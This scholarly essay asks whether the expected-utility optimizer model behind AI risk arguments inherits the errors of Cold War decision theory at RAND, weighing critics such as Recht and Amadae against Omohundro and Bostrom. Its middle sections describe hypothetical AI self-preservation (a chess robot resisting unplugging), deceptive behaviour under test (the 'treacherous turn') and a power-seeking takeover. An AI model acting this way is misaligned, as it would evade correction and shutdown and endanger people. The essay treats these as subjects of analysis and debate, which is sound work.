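# Does the Optimizer Model in AI Risk Repeat the Errors of Cold War Rationality?

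## The optimizer model and Cold War rationality

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rely on the optimizer model, which describes an advanced AI as an agent that chooses whatever actions score highest on a fixed goal. The model's mathematics comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice, which flourished in the United States after 1945 at places such as the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to advise the Air Force. Some critics think the AI literature has repeated that period's mistakes of excessive abstraction, worst-case reasoning and neglect of human judgment. Defenders reply that they meant the perfect optimizer as an idealization, not a forecast. The dispute depends on a few technical terms, and some of the confusion comes from mixing them up.

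### Expected utility and maximin

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. Most actions can lead to more than one outcome, so decision theorists rank actions by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each one counted in proportion to its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

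EU(X) = Σ P(o | X) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o | X) is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses action X, and U(o) is its utility. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Under a different rule, maximin, an agent compares the worst outcome each action could lead to and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. In *Expected utility*, the economist John Quiggin (2002) describes maximin as a criterion "focusing on the worst possible outcome" and treats it as the extreme case of giving bad outcomes extra weight. The best-known use of maximin in philosophy is by John Rawls, who argued that people would follow it if they were choosing the arrangements of a society without knowing their own place in it. He used this argument to build a theory of justice concerned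 above all with the worst-off.

Suppose action A yields 10 for certain, while action B yields 30 or 0 with equal chance. B's expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so the maximizer chooses B. The maximin agent chooses A because its worst outcome is 10, while B's is 0. If B instead yields 30 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 30p, and the maximizer prefers it whenever p is above one third. The maximin agent still refuses B at p = 0.99, when B's expected utility is 29.7. At p = 0.2, both agents choose A, the maximizer because B's expected utility is only 6 and the maximin agent because B could still yield 0.

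Critics sometimes conflate expected utility and maximin, perhaps because both reduce a decision to arithmetic. But the two rules are open to nearly opposite complaints. The complaint that the probabilities are invented applies to expected utility, while the complaint that planners dwell too much on disaster applies to maximin.

Maximizing expected utility also requires more information than maximin, because it depends on how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, while maximin needs only the order of preference. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the three values are 2, 4 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving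 the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Maximin recommends taking the umbrella in both cases.

A maximizer can still show a great deal of ordinary caution, because the figures in the A and B example are utilities, and utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, since the 9,000 ducats matter far more to him. Both men can be maximizing utility when the rich man takes the gamble and the pauper declines it.

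One argument for maximizing expected utility comes from a family of results that philosophers call representation theorems and writers on AI usually call coherence theorems. These theorems state that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous version in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are prizes with stated probabilities. They showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy their axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first. The function is unique except for the choice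 of zero point and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

The words "as if" matter because the theorem describes a pattern of preferences without specifying what goes on inside the agent. Philosophers also dispute whether every rational agent must obey the axioms, and how much follows if it does. Expected utility theory has several uses that are easy to confuse. Philosophers mostly use it as an account of how people should choose. Classical economists often used it as an account of how people do choose, or to predict choices without describing the thinking behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory's predictions about people fail in many real situations, but these failures do not settle whether people ought to follow it.

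### The basic argument for AI risk

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that a capable machine would come into conflict with people. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 article and then in a widely read book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

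The optimizer model begins with a capable system that pursues a goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short March 2008 lecture on his paper, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal and however the system is built. He then drew on von Neumann's theorem. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using time and energy without ever improving its position by its own preferences, and a rival can take its money. Under markets and natural selection, agents are penalized for such inconsistencies only when a competitor is already exploiting them. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness in advance and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro argued that the limit of this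 process is a rational economic agent, which is a maximizer.

The next claim is that the system's goal is not quite ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. The thesis is that this skill doesn't guarantee decent aims, which leaves open whether a wise or fully rational being would have them. A machine could be very good at planning and have no goal except calculating the decimals of pi, and Bostrom thought such a machine would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. The mismatch can also be subtle. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest,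 it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain achieves the goal more fully and reliably.

The argument depends mostly on the next step, that nearly every goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and that nobody switches off. Omohundro's standard example was a robot built to play chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later piece from Omohundro's website, derives the robot's resistance to unplugging directly from expected utility. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It would win 1,000 games if left running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner unplugs it before it wins any. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 900. If the robot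 can rule out the unplugging by spending time in which it would have won five games, its expected utility rises to 995. The calculation includes no fear of death or hostility to the owner. Omohundro complained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that very smart people still disputed this logic, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources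 to check the count, since each check slightly raises the probability that there are 32. If checking doesn't require the agent to give up anything it values, no other action has a higher expected utility.

He also qualified the claim more than summaries of it usually do. An agent may be indifferent to its own shutdown if it expects a successor with the same goal to carry on. An agent that faces rivals of similar power, or can't easily expand, may find that acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile. And an observer can't predict what an agent will do to get resources just from knowing that it has a reason to gather them.

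The earlier steps of the argument lead to conflict with people, who might try to switch the machine off or change its goal, and who live among, and consist of, matter it could use for something else. On this argument, good behavior beforehand offers limited reassurance, because the system cooperates only as long as that serves its goal. It stops if it expects to calculate more decimals of pi by destroying humanity. Bostrom calls this kind of change the treacherous turn, and imagines a machine that behaves better and better under test while it is weak and strikes when it is strong enough. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence "is existential catastrophe". Gallow has examined the reasoning using decision theory, and David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the appeal to instrumental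 convergence outright.

The machine in this argument is always a maximizer. It weighs outcomes by their probability and never follows maximin, so any worst-case reasoning in the AI risk literature must be in how people reason about such machines and prepare for them.

### RAND and the Cold War ideal

RAND began as a way to keep scientists working on military problems after the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND, short for "research and development", under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. RAND's *Our History* dates this to 1946, while *RAND Corporation*, a page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates it to December 1945. The project's mathematicians and engineers hoped to develop a science of war, though their first report, in May 1946, was about artificial satellites. In May 1948 the project separated from Douglas and became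 an independent nonprofit corporation.

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson, Judy L. Klein, Lorraine Daston, Rebecca Lemov, Thomas Sturm and Michael D. Gordin, describes an intellectual campaign to work out what rationality should mean and how governments could use it. The campaign ran from roughly the end of the war to the early 1980s, and RAND is one of the book's main settings. Economists, psychologists and political scientists took part as well as strategists, among them Morgenstern, Herbert Simon, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. The book calls the resulting ideal "Cold War rationality", and the publisher's summary describes it as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical".

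In *The historical contingency of rationality*, an essay review of the book, the historian of science Jeroen van Dongen (2014) explains that being rational in this sense meant following a complete set of formal rules that covered every possible situation, regardless of who was deciding or in what context. The rules could then guide momentous decisions, including those of a nuclear crisis, without a conscious mind intervening, which explains the book's title. Reason, which had included judgment and moral sense, gave way to a rationality that a machine could in principle carry out. More broadly, the book argues that this conception grew out of industrial management in the 1920s and wartime operations research, and that it owed its standing more to circumstances than to any universal validity.

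The cases in the book are more varied than the definition suggests. Planners of the Berlin airlift tried to calculate how to supply the city at the least cost. Robert Freed Bales, a Harvard social psychologist, put three or four people in a room full of recording devices and had observers sort each interaction into twelve categories, from "Shows Solidarity" to "Shows Antagonism". The Air Force paid for his work at RAND because he believed the same abstract scheme could describe how an air defense crew identifies and tracks hostile aircraft. Other researchers ran many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two suspects must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to confess. American game theorists also assumed that Soviet leaders would reason as they did, although, as van Dongen remarks, the ideal had little influence in the Soviet Union.

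Van Dongen accepts that leading American social scientists of the 1950s largely agreed on the importance of rationality in this sense, but he adds that they "hotly debated its component parts" and that the approach later produced dissenting messages as well as hawkish ones. Wolfgang Goederle's chapter summaries in *Erickson et al.: How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2016), a strongly favorable review, describe similar variety. The airlift's planners had neither the computing power nor the information to find the best solution, so they settled for "satisficing", or accepting a result that is good enough. The chapter on the Cuban missile crisis contrasts Kahn's faith in rational choice with the doubts of the psychologists Charles Osgood, who designed a program of step-by-step de-escalation, and Irving Janis, who studied how groups talk themselves into bad decisions. Goederle also observes that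 the book is a history of a small group of influential white Americans. Neither reviewer denies that there was a common ideal. But a movement that contained both optimizers and satisficers did not have one doctrine to hand down, so anyone who claims that a later field inherited its errors has to name the part that was inherited.

Van Dongen's main complaint is that the book leaves the rise of Cold War rationality largely unexplained. Game theory had very few successful uses as a guide to action, so he finds it puzzling that people expected it to work in a war room. He suggests that what advisers recommended may have mattered more than the methods they used. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear knowledge and lost his access to power. Von Neumann, whose committee recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, told military and political leaders what they already believed,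 and they kept asking for his advice. Van Dongen offers this only as a hypothesis. If he is right, the formal methods lent authority to policies that their sponsors already favored, and the mathematics is harder to blame for the advice.

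## The claim that AI risk arguments inherited Cold War errors

The charge that AI risk arguments repeat Cold War mistakes has no single author. People who make it tend to draw on writers who were mostly discussing something else, such as nuclear strategy, medical trials or the technology industry. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to stating it. His book *The Irrational Decision* came out in March 2026.

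### Recht's history of mathematical rationality

Recht traces what he calls mathematical rationality to the 1940s, when mathematicians set out to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents under uncertainty. They settled on a definition of rationality "in which every decision is a statistical question of risk", according to Ingram Academic's description of his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026). In less than a decade they developed information theory, linear programming, game theory and neural networks, according to the abstract of a talk Recht gave in May (University of Chicago, *The Irrational Decision*, 2026). These tools became the basis of computer science and, Recht argues, of a new idea of what it means to be rational. The political scientist Henry Farrell, a friend of Recht's, likens this history to *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* with more statistics and operations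 research and less economics, in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter.

One of Recht's first cases is the search for the cheapest diet that would feed an American during the Great Depression. The answer cost less than $40 a year. It consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, according to Reboot's favorable review, *How We Became (Ir)rational*. George Dantzig, who developed the standard method for linear programming (finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all linear), later had a team of human calculators spend 120 person-days on a problem of this kind. "You wouldn't call that a diet," Recht remarks in BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. The arithmetic was right, but nobody had managed to write down everything people want from food.

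Optimization worked well in other cases, such as chip design. Engineers made the problem manageable by building circuits from standard cells and letting a program search for good arrangements, and the faster chips could then run more powerful search programs. Recht points out that a chip is sealed and controlled, unlike a society of people. Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who found ways to make poker much easier to solve, told him that when she later had to simulate people in complex systems, treating their decisions as random got her 90 per cent of the way, and she gave up game theory. Politics is even harder to optimize, because people who disagree about whether to pay for a playground or a fire station have no common cost function to minimize. Recht concludes that optimization has a "sweet spot". His related argument about which tasks people can measure is also relevant to the role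 of judgment.

The book is therefore about where a method works. Reboot stresses that the book is not a polemic against every form of mathematical rationality. Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, finds it much less impassioned than Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), with more about technology's limitations than its dangers.

Two months after publication, Recht made the connection with AI risk in a blog post on Theory of Computing Report, *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (2026). He writes that the people who build large language models believe religiously in mathematical rationality and endorse the "Bostrom-Russell nonsense" that intelligence is attached to a single objective function. Russell is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and is known for the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it could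 not then fetch the coffee.

Recht doesn't argue for this verdict at length, but the rest of the post contains the beginnings of an argument. Engineers train a language model by optimization, adjusting it to make its training text as probable as possible. Yet people talk to the model in loose, ambiguous language, and Recht thinks taking its advice is more like consulting a magic eight ball than solving a linear program. If he is right, an optimizing process can produce something that doesn't behave like an optimizer, so the way a model was trained doesn't show that it is a maximizer. He also concedes that language models running as coding agents can optimize all sorts of things and speed up code better than any specialized tool he has tried, so the post leaves open what more capable agents would be like.

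Recht and Bostrom also agree on more than the word "nonsense" suggests. The diet is a small example of the mismatch between stated goals and human wishes that worries Bostrom. Recht sees this mismatch as a reason to keep such procedures away from problems nobody can specify. It alarms Bostrom because he assumes that a sufficiently capable machine would be effective on those problems too. Recht's history supports the premise that written objectives leave things out, but it casts doubt on whether a machine could optimize successfully across the whole of human life.

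The sharpest criticism of Recht's book comes from Jeremy Kun, who works on compilers and largely shares Recht's view that people overplay rationalism. Kun complains that the book never connects the academics of the 1960s and 1970s who hoped for a computational utopia with the behavioral economists, medical boards and businesspeople who now use the language of rationality to justify what they want to do. If there is a direct link, he writes, the book presents no evidence of it. He adds that the failures Recht describes could all have happened with pencil and paper. Even one of the successes, the scheme that matches American medical graduates to hospitals, ran for nearly fifty years without a computer, through a seven-hour day of hectic telephone calls.

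Recht's defenders can point to continuity in the techniques, which is much easier to document. Reboot repeats Recht's story that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, once mocked his research as a revival of 1930s optimization methods. There is also some evidence that people who use the techniques pick up habits of thought from them. In *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026), a sympathetic response, the machine learning researcher Cho says that after years of optimizing loss functions his thinking began to follow the same steps. Professional poker players memorized tables of expected values so they could play like poker programs. These examples suggest a way for errors to spread, but they don't show that writers on AI risk inherited any.

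### The machine, the analysts and the race

A critic who says that AI risk arguments inherited Cold War errors could be objecting to the model of the machine, the way analysts reason about it, or the model of the companies and states competing to build it. These three have separate histories and defenders.

AI research has explicitly borrowed a model of rationality from economics. The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in 2015 that "AI researchers aim to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes them and traces expected utility from von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage to present-day AI, where it appears under names such as reward function, objective function and, with the sign reversed, loss function. He doesn't treat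 the borrowing as a mistake. Economists coined the name *homo economicus* partly to point out how far real people depart from the theory, and Naudé thinks machines may fit it better than people do.

Naudé's own doubt about AI risk has a different basis. Expected utility works best in what Savage called small worlds, where the agent can list the relevant possibilities in advance. Naudé concludes that using it confines AI to narrow applications, where alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want without doing harm) is a less urgent concern. He published this in March 2023 and was discussing the narrow AI of the time. The inference is also weaker than it looks, because a theory that fits only small worlds may fail to describe a machine that operates in a large one, and that failure would not stop anyone from building the machine.

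In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018), the political theorist S. M. Amadae objects more fundamentally to the model of the agent, arguing that game theory and related methods removed understanding from the idea of a rational choice. On her account, a fixed procedure can settle an agent's choices once the agent has the consistent preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern required. A procedure is computable, in the sense derived from Alan Turing, if it has a finite set of precise instructions, always gives the same result, and is simple enough for a person to carry out unaided and without understanding it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accordingly observed in their leading game theory textbook that either a person or a machine could make rational decisions.

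Amadae, writing about nuclear strategy, contends that game theory favored nuclear utilization targeting selection (NUTS) over mutual assured destruction. Under NUTS, a state prepares to fight and win a nuclear war, whereas under mutual assured destruction it reserves its weapons for retaliation. Preparing to win makes a threat credible, but no one could explain what purpose victory would serve. In her view, strategists could call these preparations rational only because their theory no longer required a choice to make sense to anyone.

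Amadae's objection changes when a critic applies it to the optimizer model. An analyst who models a president as lacking understanding leaves out something presidents have. Bostrom, however, deliberately describes a machine that calculates the decimals of pi without any sense of why they would matter, to illustrate the orthogonality thesis. To use the objection against Bostrom, a critic has to show that skill at planning depends on understanding, or that a machine with understanding would choose differently.

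Farrell criticizes the analysts. He thinks that rationalists, by whom he means people who approach the world through probabilities and optimization, recast complicated problems in terms their methods can handle. They then have trouble seeing what they left out, because the limits of those methods also shape how they see the world. He writes that AI rationalism keeps showing how "starting from ridiculous premises allows you to reason your way to ridiculous results". If he is right, this would apply to much of the writing about AI risk. But his examples are mostly of enthusiasm, such as the belief that AI will soon do any human task or that good test scores mean machines are about to supersede humanity. He doesn't discuss a machine with the wrong goal, so readers who extend his criticism to Bostrom and Omohundro have to defend that step themselves.

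Cold War historians seem to have left the comparison with AI risk largely to others. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* appeared a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The closest recent case is Matias's *Strange Stability* (2026), a response to the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. Matias opens with scientists' warnings of catastrophe from 1968, which were about nuclear weapons but sound like this year's statements about AI. According to his account of Wilson's research, experts at universities and think tanks gained money and influence by advising the government and advocating arms control, under a doctrine of developing weapons without deploying them. Matias himself draws the parallel with AI, which concerns the incentives of people who give warnings. Haydn Belfield's comparison of RAND with the AI risk community is also about analysts, and neither comparison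 is a criticism of expected utility.

The model of a race has the most direct Cold War ancestry, since researchers of the period used the prisoner's dilemma to think about arms control. Two AI companies might each prefer that nobody build a dangerous system, yet each build one for fear that the other will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most alarmed writers on AI, treat this model with caution. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn that simple game-theoretic explanations often oversimplify human psychology, though they allow that this one may contain a grain of truth. Whether companies are in such a race affects how likely someone is to build a dangerous machine, but not whether the machine would be a maximizer or whether a maximizer would be dangerous. The dispute over the optimizer model therefore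 concerns only the machine and the analysts.

### When origins count as evidence

Even if a historian could trace the optimizer model step by step from von Neumann to Bostrom, this would not show that the model is wrong. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Probability theory grew out of seventeenth-century questions about gambling, but using it doesn't cause an insurer to make a gambler's mistakes. The ancestry that Naudé describes also belongs to AI research as a whole, including the programs that play chess and recommend films. If it discredited Bostrom's machine, it would discredit those programs too, even though they work.

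The origin of a belief can still be evidence about whether it is true, for example when people have no better reason to hold it than trust in its source. If strategists adopted formal models because these pleased the Air Force, and writers on AI adopted them because strategists and economists had made them respectable, then the models' long use would not be evidence of their accuracy. Van Dongen's suggestion that von Neumann kept his influence by telling officials what they already believed is evidence of this sort, and so is Wilson's research on advisers. Such evidence matters much less once someone gives an independent argument for the belief. Omohundro gave one when he claimed that a self-improving machine would remove its own inconsistencies, and a critic has to answer that claim on its merits, whoever funded the theorem behind it.

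A tool's origins also matter when it still relies on assumptions that suited its first use. Amadae says that game theory developed alongside military problems and is best suited to antagonistic encounters. If so, an analyst who applies it to something else should check whether the antagonism comes from the situation or from the model. For AI risk, this would mean asking whether the machine comes into conflict with people because of facts about resources and off-switches, or because the model represents everyone else as an obstacle or a means. The history of game theory is a reason to ask this question, but answering it requires examining the AI argument itself.

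The remaining argument rests on the method's track record. A method that has failed repeatedly deserves suspicion if the new problem shares the features that caused the earlier failures. But Recht's examples include a success, with chips, as well as a failure, with the diet, so anyone who appeals to the record has to explain why AI risk belongs with the failures.

### Four conditions for the charge

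Neither Recht, Farrell nor Amadae sets out everything that would have to be true for the charge to succeed. The following four conditions are a reconstruction, which joins their separate complaints into one argument:

1. The optimizer model omits some feature of real agents or real decisions.
2. The same omission misled Cold War analysts.
3. The conclusion that advanced AI could be catastrophic depends on that omission.
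4. The people who use the model do not correct for it.

Every model meets the first condition, since a model that omitted nothing would be as complicated as the world. The other conditions must concern the same omission, so it matters which one the critic has in mind. Amadae says the model omits understanding, and Recht says it omits whatever people can't measure or agree on. Naudé, following Herbert Simon, points to limits on computation, which prevent both machines and people from comparing every option. Cho mentions that a decision that is best on average may be wrong for the individual it affects. A critic who shows that one of these omissions misled the generals and that a different one weakens Bostrom's argument has not shown that the argument inherited the generals' error.

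The second condition requires a historical case in which analysts gave worse advice because of what their model left out. A decline in their reputation isn't enough. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, on a page about the research behind *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, says that the "action intellectuals" of the 1960s had promised victory on all fronts and lost much of their prestige with the American defeat in Vietnam. But their models may have had little to do with that defeat. Amadae herself reports that Thomas Schelling used the prisoner's dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction, while Herman Kahn, who trusted the same kind of formal rationality, favored preparing to fight. If similar methods could support opposing doctrines, what the methods omitted can't by itself explain why Kahn's prevailed. Amadae could answer that the error was in both doctrines, since both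 included mass killing as a possible move in a game. A critic who can't meet the second condition may still have a good objection to the optimizer model, but it will be an objection about AI that the Cold War history doesn't support.

One can test the third condition by restoring the missing feature and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The chess robot in the previous section resisted being unplugged because resisting raised its expected wins from 900 to 995. Now suppose it accepts any plan with at least 850 expected wins. It then has no need to resist, because doing nothing meets the threshold, although its rule still allows resistance. If the threshold is 950, only resisting meets it. In this example, the danger depends on how demanding the goal is, not on maximizing as such.

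AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* suggests that there may be many possible systems that make a desired result much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do, because they don't search for novel methods or rewrite themselves to be more consistent. Kun gives a modest example from his own work on compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler's goals are clear and measurable, yet engineers split the job into separate passes and settle most decisions by rules of thumb, because optimizing the whole program at once would take too long. If advanced AI turned out like this, the argument for catastrophe would depend heavily on factors the optimizer model leaves out. But AI Impacts also says that people, who are far from perfect maximizers, already seem enough like them to be alarming.

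The fourth condition separates a blind spot from a harmless simplification. An engineer who ignores friction and then allows for it in the final design has made no mistake. Farrell's essay bears most directly on this condition because he claims that rationalists' tools and measures hide the problems their methods can't solve. If he is right, they will tend not to notice that a correction is necessary. But he also quotes Simon, a leading figure of Cold War rationality, advising the designers of cities and economies to stop trying to optimize a utility function, so at least one insider had noticed. Bostrom's exceptions to instrumental convergence and the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares about game theory are also corrections, at least on paper. A caveat does little good if it doesn't change the author's conclusion, so a critic has to check whether these writers' concessions affect the probabilities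 and policies they defend.

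## What the optimizer model leaves out

RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the game now called the prisoner's dilemma on people almost as soon as they had devised it. In 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play it 100 times in a row. This was an early case of a formal model of choice failing to predict what intelligent people did, and the argument over why it failed bears on what a model of an AI can safely omit.

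### A game played a hundred times

In every round, each man chose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, which favored one player. Alchian's payoff comes first in each cell below, and Williams's second.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
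| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

If Williams cooperates, Alchian gets 1 by defecting and 0.5 by cooperating. If Williams defects, Alchian gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Alchian does better by defecting either way, and so does Williams. But if both defect, Alchian gets 0 and Williams gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.5 and 1 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium as John Nash had just defined the term, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only his own choice.

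The two men mostly ignored it. According to the count Flood published in 1952, they both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in only 14. Williams cooperated 78 times and Alchian 68. Alchian earned 40 and Williams 65. They would have earned 0 and 50 if both had always defected, and 50 and 100 if both had always cooperated. In Rosser's (2013) account, told from Alchian's side, Williams, the mathematician, was the first to try cooperating, and Alchian was slow to reciprocate but eventually did. Cooperation then broke down just before the last round.

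Nash, who was visiting RAND, was reportedly so upset by this that he turned away from game theory. Rosser tells this as a curious story, but it doesn't fit well with the calm defense of the theory in Nash's note to Flood. Nash objected that Flood and Dresher had run a single large game with 100 moves, not 100 trials of one small game. In the large game, a player's strategy includes how he will react to what the other has done so far.

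Nash knew that repeating the game doesn't by itself justify cooperation when both players know which round is the last. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both should defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the start. Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only strict equilibrium, but he pointed out that another pair of strategies comes very close to being one. In that pair, each man cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Against such an opponent, Alchian earns 50 by cooperating throughout and can earn at most 50.5, by defecting only in the last round. Nash thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through, so one should expect cooperation with a flurry of defection at the end, which is roughly what happened.

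The single-round model left out the other 99 rounds, while the 100-round model assumed more reasoning than the players could do. Machines might not have that limit. If two machines could each do the whole calculation and count on the other to do it, they would defect in all 100 rounds and earn totals of 0 and 50.

One pair of RAND employees can't establish how people behave in general. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly, but other experimenters found little cooperation and called the conjecture unsubstantiated. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reported techniques that produced more cooperation. He attributed the conflicting results to differences in experimental method between economists and psychologists. Ten years after the first experiment, RAND researchers were still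 arguing about how well the abstraction described real people, which is evidence against the idea that they took it for granted.

### Modelism

RAND's analysts also had doubts about the larger models they built for the Air Force. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) comes from a lecture in a one-week course for Air Force audiences. Systems analysis meant planning whole weapons systems for conditions five to fifteen years ahead, and the course aimed to teach students to read such studies more critically. The lecture uses an invented example in which bombers attack two airfields. The planes must get through an area defense covering the approach, then through local defenses around each field. The planner must divide a fixed budget between planes and bombs.

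The first model replaced every chance event with its average, and a second, more accurate model simulated the chance events with random numbers. For most ways of dividing a budget of $100 million, the first model overestimated the damage. But a division that did well in the first model also did well in the second, so leaving out chance was harmless for a planner who only wanted to know what to buy, and using averages took about a tenth of the work.

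Kahn and Mann next proposed that the commander wait until his planes were through the area defense, see how many were left, and only then assign them to targets. In their model, this did better than a fixed plan. But under the heading "Modelism", they admitted that "we have pushed our model much too far". The calculation had treated the area defense as a thin barrier with open space behind it where the planes could regroup. Real defenses leave no such gap, so planes that waited for orders would fly roundabout routes under fire, and the enemy would shoot down more of them. They also admitted that they had exaggerated the gain on their chart because the true gain was too small to see.

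The example is more useful than a general warning about abstraction because it applies the same model to two questions. The model's omissions about geography did not affect its answer on how many planes to buy, but they invalidated its answer on when to choose targets. Nobody could have discovered this by asking how realistic the model was overall.

In the lecture, Kahn and Mann also suggested that it might make more sense for the planner to seek the best chance of reaching some satisfactory level of damage than the greatest average damage. They took 30 per cent destruction to be enough to deny the enemy a handsome victory, and 60 per cent to be enough to win such a victory. With 14 planes and 6 bombs, sending everything against one airfield gives a 65 per cent chance of reaching the lower level and no chance of reaching the higher. Splitting the force reduces the first chance to 39 per cent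 but raises the second to 2 per cent. The planner can't calculate which plan is better until someone decides what the force is meant to achieve.

Kahn and Mann also wrote a companion memorandum, *Ten Common Pitfalls*, as a chapter for a book they never completed. The blogger Robert Zarate, quoted in Zenpundit's *The Clown Prince of the Unthinkable* (2008), says it examines problems that distort policy analysts' work, with a comic drawing by Kahn for each. Kahn and Mann say it began as a "diatribe against certain common practices" and that they toned it down for the sake of manners.

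Others at RAND had similar worries. Four years after his games with Williams, Alchian wrote an internal paper with Reuben Kessel, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (1954), which raised the possibility that such studies would do "more harm than good" in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used them changed. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that optimization can never be complete and that the question matters more than the model. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, Quade (1966) was still explaining the problems with "nonquantifiables" and the analyst's own bias.

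This record rules out the simplest version of the charge, that Cold War analysts mistook their models for the world because it never occurred to them that the two might differ. The warnings are good evidence that analysts at RAND saw the danger, but much weaker evidence that they avoided it. People rarely write diatribes against practices that nobody follows, and the warnings continued for at least twelve years.

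### Computation, training and roles

The optimizer model also has critics within AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes a set of assumptions it calls preferentist, including that people approximately maximize a utility function and that engineers should design and analyze AI systems as maximizers of expected utility. The paper describes itself as a broad review with brief arguments, and it doesn't claim that any of them is decisive.

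Much of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper is about what the optimizer model leaves out of people, but omissions weaken the model only if they concern the machine. The paper argues, for example, that a reward function can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because the usual kind adds up scores for separate moments and a promise links one moment to another. If this is right, giving a machine a goal that captures what we want is even harder than it looks, which supports Bostrom's worry about mismatched goals.

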